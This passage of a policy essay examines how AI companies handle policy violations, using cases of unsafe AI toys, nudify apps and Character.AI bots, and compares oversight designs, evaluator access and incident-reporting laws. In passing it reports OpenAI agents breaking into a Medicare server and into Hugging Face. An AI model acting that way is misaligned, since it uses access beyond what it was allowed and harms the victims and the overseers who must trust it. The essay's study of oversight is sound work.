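If a company detects 80% of violations and deals properly with half of those, it deals properly with 40% of all violations. Raising the detection rate to 90% brings this to 45%. Keeping detection at 80% but dealing properly with 80% of detected violations brings it to 64%. Apart from figures on appeals, companies publish almost nothing about how often they deal properly with the violations they detect.

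Outsiders can help improve either number, but they need different information for each. Anyone with an account can improve r by finding a forbidden chatbot on a public page, as a reporter might. To improve a, an outsider has to know what the company already knew. The Journal learned of a debate among OpenAI's employees. Australians got the Medicare dates from documents that a senator had asked a minister to release, and Doe has taken her claims to a court that may order OpenAI to produce its records. A journalist with only a ChatGPT account could not have found any of this, which is part of the argument for laws that make companies report incidents even when no one asks.

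## Whether the fixes last and whom they reach

A removal that follows a news story does less good if the same product is back on sale within months, or if similar products stay up because no reporter tested them. Checking for either takes a second test, which few newsrooms run. Most of the evidence comes from a consumer group that tests toys every year, a watchdog that searched the app stores twice in 2026, and reporters who kept returning to Character.AI.

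How much a fix covers matters too. A company that receives a list of violations can delete only the items on it, remove everything of the same kind, or change how it looks for violations.

### A teddy bear called Kumma

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a built-in chatbot, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations that researchers from the US PIRG Education Fund had with toys like it. Owners could choose the bear's AI model. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked which "would be the most fun to explore" when it used the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a model from the French company Mistral, it gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light the matches.

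PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. On the dates alone this is grade 3, but it is hard to think of another reason for OpenAI to single out a small toymaker that week. In *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them". But PIRG had held long, explicit conversations with a toy running on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after the group published them.

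FoloToy stopped selling all its products, spent a week on what it called a safety audit, and put them back on sale on November 24.

It is unclear which model the bear ran on after that. When sales resumed, FoloToy's web portal offered customers two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, and Landymore concluded that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing the company to use its models again. Three days later, AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. R.J. Cross, the PIRG researcher who tested the bear, still saw GPT-5.1 in the portal's menu in December. According to Mashable's *ChatGPT in children’s toys* (2026), OpenAI said it had not reversed the suspension but did not explain how its models could appear there, and FoloToy did not answer.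 The menu may have been wrong, or FoloToy may have been getting the models through another company, in which case banning FoloToy's account had not kept OpenAI's models out of the toy.

The bear improved. In December, Kumma deflected the questions about kink and matches that Cross had asked before. Cross called this "kind of the bare minimum", and the test was easy to pass because FoloToy knew exactly which topics had caused the trouble. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's next annual test, which was harder, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, where the filters on two other toys became less reliable.

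So the fix has lasted a year. FoloToy probably deserves more credit than OpenAI, because OpenAI's suspension could not have changed what the bear said when it ran on Mistral. FoloToy says it tightened its content rules, and Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. But FoloToy might not have acted without the suspension and the press coverage.

### The other toys

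After OpenAI suspended FoloToy, Cross said in a statement quoted by Futurism that removing one product was "a good step, but far from a systemic fix". Within a month, PIRG had found the same fault in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up that, according to Futurism, also purportedly ran on an OpenAI model. Alilo promised "a rigorous and detailed review", but in PIRG's 2026 tests the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach and knives. The same testers had made much the same criticism of both toymakers within a month, but only FoloToy fixed its product. FoloToy had lost its supplier, at least officially, and had halted its own sales. There is no public record of either happening to Alilo, but two companies are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes.

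OpenAI seems to have acted against the developer PIRG named but not against similar developers. In March 2026, PIRG researchers signed up for developer access to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI and faced "no substantive vetting", according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. They also found more than two dozen toys whose makers advertised them as running on leading AI models. OpenAI may have improved its automated checks on existing developers by then, which a sign-up test would not detect, but it still wasn't asking new developers questions that would have identified a toymaker in advance. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested to Mashable that AI companies could require training or certification before they license a model for such uses.

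Shops followed the same pattern at first. In November 2026, NBC News found that a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, would describe massacres and gang rape in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull the cat after NBC contacted them, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon did not reply and kept selling it. Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements, but those controls had not blocked the cat.

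Amazon then changed course quickly. By November 20 it too had removed flagged products, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). By December 2, after the campaigners' letter, it was well on the way to removing most toys with AI chatbots. This removal and Amazon's approval requirement for brands address AI toys as a class, but they depend on Amazon recognising which products are AI toys. The campaigners had found more than 50 on its US site, and many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as three while setting the age range at 16 to 18. Fairplay said a few toys had already "slipped through the cracks".

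### Apps that undress people

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. In April 2024, Apple removed three after 404 Media sent it the links. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 on Apple's store and 55 on Google's. Apple removed 28 after hearing from the group and CNBC, and later restored two, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026). Google suspended several. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026) notes that Apple had rated some of the apps as suitable for children as young as four.

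Tech Transparency Project checked the Apple and Google app stores again eleven weeks later. For its report *Dangerous by Design*, researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "deepnude", then downloaded and tested the top ten apps for each. About 40% of the apps could show women nude or scantily clad. The stores also ran ads for similar apps next to the search results. After reporters inquired, Apple removed 15 of the apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

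These two rounds don't measure how fast the apps came back. January's figure is a count of apps and April's is a share of search results, so the total could have fallen by half without the April search showing it. Some of the apps in the second round may also be ones the stores left up in the first. Still, a small number of new apps could have offset the removals. If eleven new nudify apps reached Apple's store each month, about 28 would have arrived between the two reports, as many as Apple had taken down.

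The April search is better evidence about detection. A store could begin looking for nudify apps by typing "nudify" into its own search box. Three months after a widely reported investigation, that search still led customers to such apps and still brought up advertisements. Both companies had evidently treated the January list as a list of apps to delete, and had done little to stop people from finding such apps through search.

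Meta says it has gone further with advertisements for the same tools. In June 2025, CBS News found hundreds of these ads on Meta's platforms, and Meta removed them, deleted the pages behind them and blocked the web addresses. Days later it sued the Hong Kong company behind one app, CrushAI, saying the company had kept placing ads despite repeated removals. In response, Meta also announced new technology to detect such ads even when they contain no nudity. Finding out whether it works would require repeating the CBS search.

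### The same names on Character.AI

Character.AI deleted its Sandy Hook and Uvalde bots in October 2024, after Gazetteer SF's article. In December 2024, Futurism found more bots on the service that were based on school shooters.

Jeffrey Epstein characters have kept appearing there over an even longer period. The company removed Epstein bots in October 2024, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found "Bestie Epstein" a year later, and Gadget Review found more Epstein-themed characters a few months later. A search for the surname would have found these characters. The company seems to have deleted the ones it was told about without reliably adding Epstein's name to whatever list covered Hitler's.

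Users have created millions of characters, and some forbidden ones will always get through. The number of such bots may have fallen a lot despite three discoveries in about sixteen months, but no one outside the company has the counts. Character.AI's most effective step was probably barring teenagers from talking to its chatbots in autumn 2025. The ban didn't depend on characters' names, so it reduced the danger to teenagers from every character, including those no reporter had found. By then the company was also facing lawsuits and an order from the Federal Trade Commission, so press reports were only part of the reason for the ban. xAI's restrictions on Grok had similar gaps when reporters retested them, although the flood of images on Grok's public account did subside.

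### Who gets a reporter's attention

If companies mostly fix what outsiders name, then what outsiders look at matters a great deal. PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, while Amazon's US site alone listed more than 50.

News organisations or campaign groups based in the United States or Britain raised thirteen of the fourteen cases compared earlier. At least half of the fourteen concern children or celebrities. Only the Microsoft case involves a service sold mainly to organisations, and it is also the only one in which most of the people harmed live outside the English-speaking world. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because a search in English will mostly find reporters who write in English.

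Better data exist for Facebook. In 2021 the Guardian reported, based on documents from Sophie Zhang, that the company had moved quickly against political manipulation in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, but slowly or not at all in Afghanistan, Iraq, Mongolia, Mexico and much of Latin America. Zhang attributed this to Facebook prioritizing cases that might embarrass it. The same year, the New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook gave the United States 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook said the figure was incomplete because it left out outside fact-checkers.

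These figures are evidence against the idea that the press makes up for what companies miss. Outside scrutiny would be most useful where internal detection is weakest, but Facebook's own effort and the threat of bad publicity both seem to have been concentrated in the same few countries. The two AI-made nude images that reached the Oversight Board fit this pattern, since Meta at first blocked copies only of the image of the American woman, which had been in the news. No one seems to have published a comparison by country or language for AI developers.

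Some harms are very hard for reporters to observe. PIRG can buy a teddy bear and test its answers, but it can't hear what the bear says to a child at home. Business use is even harder to see. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants, a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI adds to this problem by requiring licensees to get written permission before disclosing that a product uses its technology, although Mashable notes that developers may name a specific model in some cases. Cross said the rule makes it harder to connect faults in different toys that run on the same model. Reporters can't test unreleased models at all, so none could have tested the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

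### Whether one case can change an industry

A defender of the press can reply that reporters don't need to find everything, because one scandal may frighten a whole industry into checking its own products, including those that outsiders can't see.

The scandal over Grok's image editing is a good test of whether publicity about one product leads to action on others, because few AI stories have had more coverage. It peaked in mid-January 2026, and Apple privately threatened xAI over it. Apple and Google both had good reason to check whether other apps did the same thing. Yet at the end of that month, the Tech Transparency Project found about a hundred listings for such apps across the two stores, which neither the stores nor the apps' makers had taken down.

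The evidence from toys gives the reply more support, but change there has been slow. Two months after the Kumma story, Common Sense Media (2026) advised against AI toys for children aged five and under. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses in Common Sense Media's tests were unsuitable for children. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, but it gives little sign that other manufacturers had moved quickly to fix their products.

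In a January letter to OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel, the California State Senate (2026) cited PIRG's finding about the bear and asked for the companies' plans to protect children. The same month, a state senator introduced a bill to stop sales of AI chatbot toys for four years. The governor signed it in September, and the moratorium takes effect more than thirteen months after PIRG's report. It covers companion chatbot toys for children under 16, whether or not anyone has tested them. Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had already made legislators wary of chatbots, so the finding about Kumma was not the only reason they acted.

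Amazon told KQED that it won't sell AI toys in California once the law takes effect (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). New York's moratorium begins in February 2027, but most other states have no such law. Brands that Amazon approves could presumably return in those states, but the company has not publicly described its approval process.

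## What each view implies for external oversight

The US Congress has a similar problem with government agencies, which know far more about their own work than legislators do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways of monitoring them. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress conducted few patrols because it relied on alarms, which took less of its time and effort, and not because it neglected oversight, as critics thought.

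An AI company's classifiers are a kind of patrol, as is a regulator's inspection of them. Press inquiries, user reports and researchers' emails are alarms.

### When alarms are cheaper, and when they fail

Suppose that inspecting one item costs c, and that a share p of all items break the rules. If the inspector overlooks nothing, each violation found costs c / p. Suppose also that checking a complaint costs h and that a share v of complaints are right, so each violation found this way costs h / v. The patrol is cheaper when

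c / p < h / v

If a complaint costs $20 in staff time to check and one in five is right, each violation costs $100 to find. If staff instead read conversations at $2 each and one in 10,000 breaks the rules, each violation costs $20,000. Software that scans a conversation for a hundredth of a cent brings this down to $1, plus the cost of reviewing its mistakes. Patrols therefore suit violations that software can recognise, such as known images of child abuse, while alarms suit rare violations that only a person would recognise.

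Ordinary users can be good at spotting problems that companies miss. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users found that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, although the company said it had tested for bias. The paper also cites a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software and learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

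Oversight that relies on outside reports fails when nobody sees the problem, or when people see it and don't report it. Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's agent in its own server, so it could not complain. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares inspection systems across industries, cites research in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods complained less about their streets. But early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator seem, if anything, to have come more from minority neighbourhoods.

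For a complaint to lead to action, someone has to believe it. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe a split between scholars who assume that expert agencies will systematically mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight can prevent this. An overseer of AI companies faces the same uncertainty when a company disputes a report, as Meta did when it called the Wall Street Journal's chatbot tests "manufactured".

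Patrols have a different weakness, because inspectors find only what they test for. Raji and colleagues note that a US standards agency tested face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The agency measured them in 2019, after the Gender Shades audit served as an alarm and alerted it to the problem. It found that some software made up to 100 times more errors on Asian and African American faces than on white men's.

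### What each view would have an overseer do

If internal detection accounts for nearly all enforcement, an overseer should concentrate on improving it. Taken at face value, Facebook's figures for the second half of 2025 imply about 330 million violations. Raising the share detected by one percentage point would catch 3.3 million more, about 21 times the number of actions Facebook took after formal notices. On this view, public money is best spent on a patrol that tests companies' detection systems, and a better complaints form would make little difference.

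Someone who thinks outside exposure drives the enforcement actions that matter would spend money on helping more people test products and report problems, because reporters and campaign groups test only a few. They would also want companies to give these reports the same priority as a journalist's email. This means better reporting channels, access to data, and legal protection for researchers and employees.

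The third view implies that patrols and alarms are not enough if the company can ignore what they find. Its supporters would send a copy of each serious report to someone who can fine the company or cut off its business, and would penalize missed deadlines. They would also worry about regulators who open investigations and never finish them.

Most of the current proposals combine these designs, and each depends on something that another proposal would have to supply.

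### Recording what triggered each action

A trigger field would record what first led a company to look at a violation. The options could include the company's own software, an employee's search, a user, a researcher, a journalist, another company, a regulator and a lawsuit. The company would publish the totals in its transparency report. The Digital Services Act database already has a source field, but it has no option for the press.

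The field would need two dates, one for the company's first internal signal and one for the first outside report. Suppose a classifier flagged a chatbot in March, nobody reviewed the flag, and a reporter asked about the chatbot in June. With only one date, the company could credit the classifier and leave out the three-month delay. The record should also cover changes to the company's own products, which current statistics omit.

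This would supply the evidence missing from the dispute between the three views, but companies would fill in the field themselves. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) reviewed the risk reports that large platforms write for the European Commission. None appeared fully transparent about its data and calculations, and X had redacted so many moderation figures that the public could not check them. Even so, regulators can use a company's own reports against it. The Commission cited TikTok's risk assessments when it opened an investigation into the company's handling of Romania's 2024 presidential election.

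An auditor could check the trigger field, but a random sample of actions would not work well. If the auditor examined 300 of Facebook's 184 million database entries and found no press inquiry behind any of them, up to about 1% of all entries could still have begun with one. That would be about 1.8 million entries, ten times the number that followed formal notices. The auditor would do better to start with inquiries in the press office's inbox that named specific items, then check how staff coded the actions that followed.

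### A reporting channel with deadlines and written reasons

Under this proposal, anyone could report a breach of a company's usage policy and get a case number. The company would have to decide within a fixed time, perhaps one day for a danger to life and two weeks for most other harms, and explain its decision in writing. The Digital Services Act already requires companies to acknowledge notices and explain their decisions, but only for allegedly illegal content, and it sets no fixed number of days.

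A deadline would help people like Jane Doe, who alleges in her lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged her report about her stalker and then did nothing. A duty to decide and give reasons would have forced OpenAI either to act or to put its refusal on record.

Companies may meet the deadline by making bad decisions. A company that faces a fine for lateness may delete whatever people report, or send everyone the same explanation. People could also use AI to file thousands of false reports against a rival's product. Publishing how many decisions the company later reversed would reveal some of this, and a regulator could read a sample of the explanations.

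Raji and colleagues suggest that people should also be able to complain to a public body through a national incident reporting system for algorithms, similar to those for medicines and aviation. Individual complaints can be unreliable, but in one study Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. A regulator could similarly use complaints about AI products to decide which companies to inspect first. It would have to correct for the fact that some people rarely complain, so that its inspections don't favor areas where people are more confident about complaining.

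### Trusted flaggers for AI products

Point de Contact is a French organisation that the regulator Arcom has recognised as a trusted flagger. In 2025 it sent 29,640 notifications to online platforms, which removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%, according to a summary of its first transparency report on the EU website Better Internet for Kids. The removal rate for child protection content was 99.88%.

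These numbers are surprisingly large, given that the eight largest social media platforms reported only about 3,500 actions after notices from all trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025. That pace would yield about 7,000 actions a year, roughly a quarter of the removals that Point de Contact alone counts. Most of its notifications may have gone to other services, or the large platforms may have recorded some of them under a different label. The trigger field would have to resolve this kind of discrepancy.

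The 97% doesn't prove that official recognition makes platforms more responsive. Point de Contact probably reports material that is plainly illegal, and platforms might have removed most of it after an ordinary user's report. A fair test would send similar items through both channels.

Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act report illegal content on online platforms, so AI products would need a different scheme. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may break its developer's rules without breaking the law. Regulators could recognise groups that already test AI products, such as the PIRG Education Fund for toys, and require developers to respond quickly when these groups report breaches of the developers' own policies. Their reports would then get the same priority as a journalist's, even when the findings wouldn't make a publishable story.

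Recognition would probably go first to established organisations in rich countries, which already get companies' attention most easily. A flagger also can't report problems it lacks the staff or language skills to find, and it may hesitate to criticise a company that funds it.

### Protection for researchers and employees

People who test a system without permission can face legal trouble as well as account bans. Raji and colleagues list a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising, Instagram's legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and subpoenas that the facial recognition company Clearview AI sent to civil society groups. A company can withdraw a voluntary safe harbour at any time, so a law would offer firmer protection. The law would need limits, such as a ban on taking other users' data, to stop criminals from using research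 as a cover.

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would find, such as OpenAI's internal debate, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, about whether to call the police. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers and violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Its list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

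### The firings at OpenAI

The lack of protection for contact with evaluators became a practical question in autumn 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

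OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly said what each researcher did.

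Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

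In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also wrote that the abrupt firings were making other employees afraid to speak.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can be motivated by safety and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can apply a real rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. Whoever is right, an engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator will probably say less to the next one.

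OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators, giving written reasons when it dismisses someone who has dealt with an evaluator, and letting an independent person review the dismissal. A complete exemption from confidentiality would go too far, since an employee could hand over a model or customers' private data and call it a safety disclosure.

### Contact between staff and evaluators since the firings

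The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The work with METR continued. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

It is harder to tell whether access has narrowed. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes more limited access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able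 to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this term and Apollo's right to say publicly when OpenAI refuses. The attestation rule is reasonable in principle, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. The rule about first contact is more worrying, because an employee who wants to say that managers ignored a warning may have no way to tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

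There is no evidence that the firings led to these restrictions, and disputes about access had started earlier. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. Constantin (2026) reported on September 22, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before they published them.

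### Audits by independent bodies

An auditor with access to a company's records could examine violations the company already knows about, which reporters can seldom do. But audits vary widely in how they are set up. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be no better than the company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has little obligation afterwards.

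They draw on evidence from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed better cleanliness during inspection periods. Another study attributed deficiencies in audits by the accounting firm PwC partly to managers who screened the information and interviews auditors received. OpenAI's list of approved employees could cause the same problem.

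Judged by this evidence, OpenAI's pilots have both strengths and weaknesses. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

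The four pilots focus on how models behave during training and inside the company. They are not meant to measure how OpenAI handles a complaint about a custom GPT or a customer's toy, so someone would have to audit enforcement separately.

Such an audit could start with *a*, the share of detected violations that a company handles properly. The company has these cases on file, so an auditor could reread 400 chosen at random and estimate *a* to within about five percentage points. This is far easier than measuring recall for a rare harm. The auditor should also reread a sample of the outside reports that the company rejected.

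Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors would be more independent if a regulator or accreditation body chose them and a central fund paid them. They also propose an oversight board like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Auditors would still need strict privacy rules, because their work would include reading people's conversations with chatbots.

Even a sound audit can mislead if its scope is narrow. Clearview AI claimed that its system was "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. That result did not address the legal disputes over how the company had collected photos of people's faces.

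### Mandatory incident reports

Incident-reporting laws take some of the decision about disclosure away from the company. The table shows what three of them require.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
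| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents that meet the law's definition | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

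The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

These laws address the kind of delay seen in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not report it until September 10. A 15-day limit starting on August 12 would have required a report by August 27, and a five-day limit would have required one by August 17.

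California's law would probably not have covered the breach. Its category for loss of control over a model requires death or bodily injury, and its category for catastrophic harm starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious enough, or that the code did not cover an experimental model attacking an Australian server. The laws also require companies to report to the authorities but not to the victim.

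No regulator seems to have announced an enforcement action that began with a report under any of these laws, but it is too early to conclude that the reports are useless. California exempts them from its public records law, and its annual anonymised summaries begin only in 2027. A regulator could also have used a report to get a problem fixed privately.

A more basic problem is that the deadlines begin when a company discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred. Companies that search their logs carefully will therefore have more to report than companies that never look. A reporting law would work better if companies were also required to keep and search their logs, and independent auditors could check whether they do.

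### A report from a researcher without press contacts

A graduate student in Nairobi might find a chatbot character that has 40,000 chats, claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, and tells people in Swahili to stop taking their medication. The platform's rules prohibit this. She knows no reporters, so today she would press the report button and might never hear back.

To confirm the problem, a researcher has to pose as a patient, which breaks the platform's terms. A legal safe harbour would let her do this without risking a lawsuit or the loss of the account that holds her evidence. If she then files a report on Monday, marked as a danger to life, and the platform has one day to decide, she gets an answer by Tuesday.

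Suppose the platform's reviewer reads no Swahili, sees a disclaimer on the character's page and wrongly rejects the report. Because the platform must give its reasons, the person who made the report knows to send a translation showing that the character contradicts its disclaimer. She can also send the report to a trusted flagger, a recognised organisation whose reports the platform must prioritise, if one has someone who reads Swahili. If the platform still refuses, a copy of the file goes to a regulator. On the third view, this is the first step that gives the platform a strong reason to reverse its decision.

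When the platform removes the character, the trigger field names an outside researcher and gives the date of her first report. If a classifier flagged the character months earlier, the field shows that too. A moderator who raised the problem internally could tell an auditor why nobody acted, if the company's rules allowed it.

An audit probably wouldn't reverse the rejection of her report. If the platform rejects 100,000 reports a year and an auditor rereads 400, the chance of picking hers is 0.4%. But if wrongly rejected reports in Swahili make up 5% of all rejections, the auditor should see about 20 of them, enough to show that the platform needs reviewers who speak the language.

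The incident-reporting laws would help her little. She has found dangerous advice but no known injury, and the platform may not have built the underlying model. If a user died after following the advice, EU law might require the model's developer to report the death, but only if the law covered the case and the developer learned of the model's part in it.

The platform might also delete this character and leave a dozen similar ones online. To prevent that, the rules for written reasons could require the platform to state whether and how staff searched for similar characters, and what they found.
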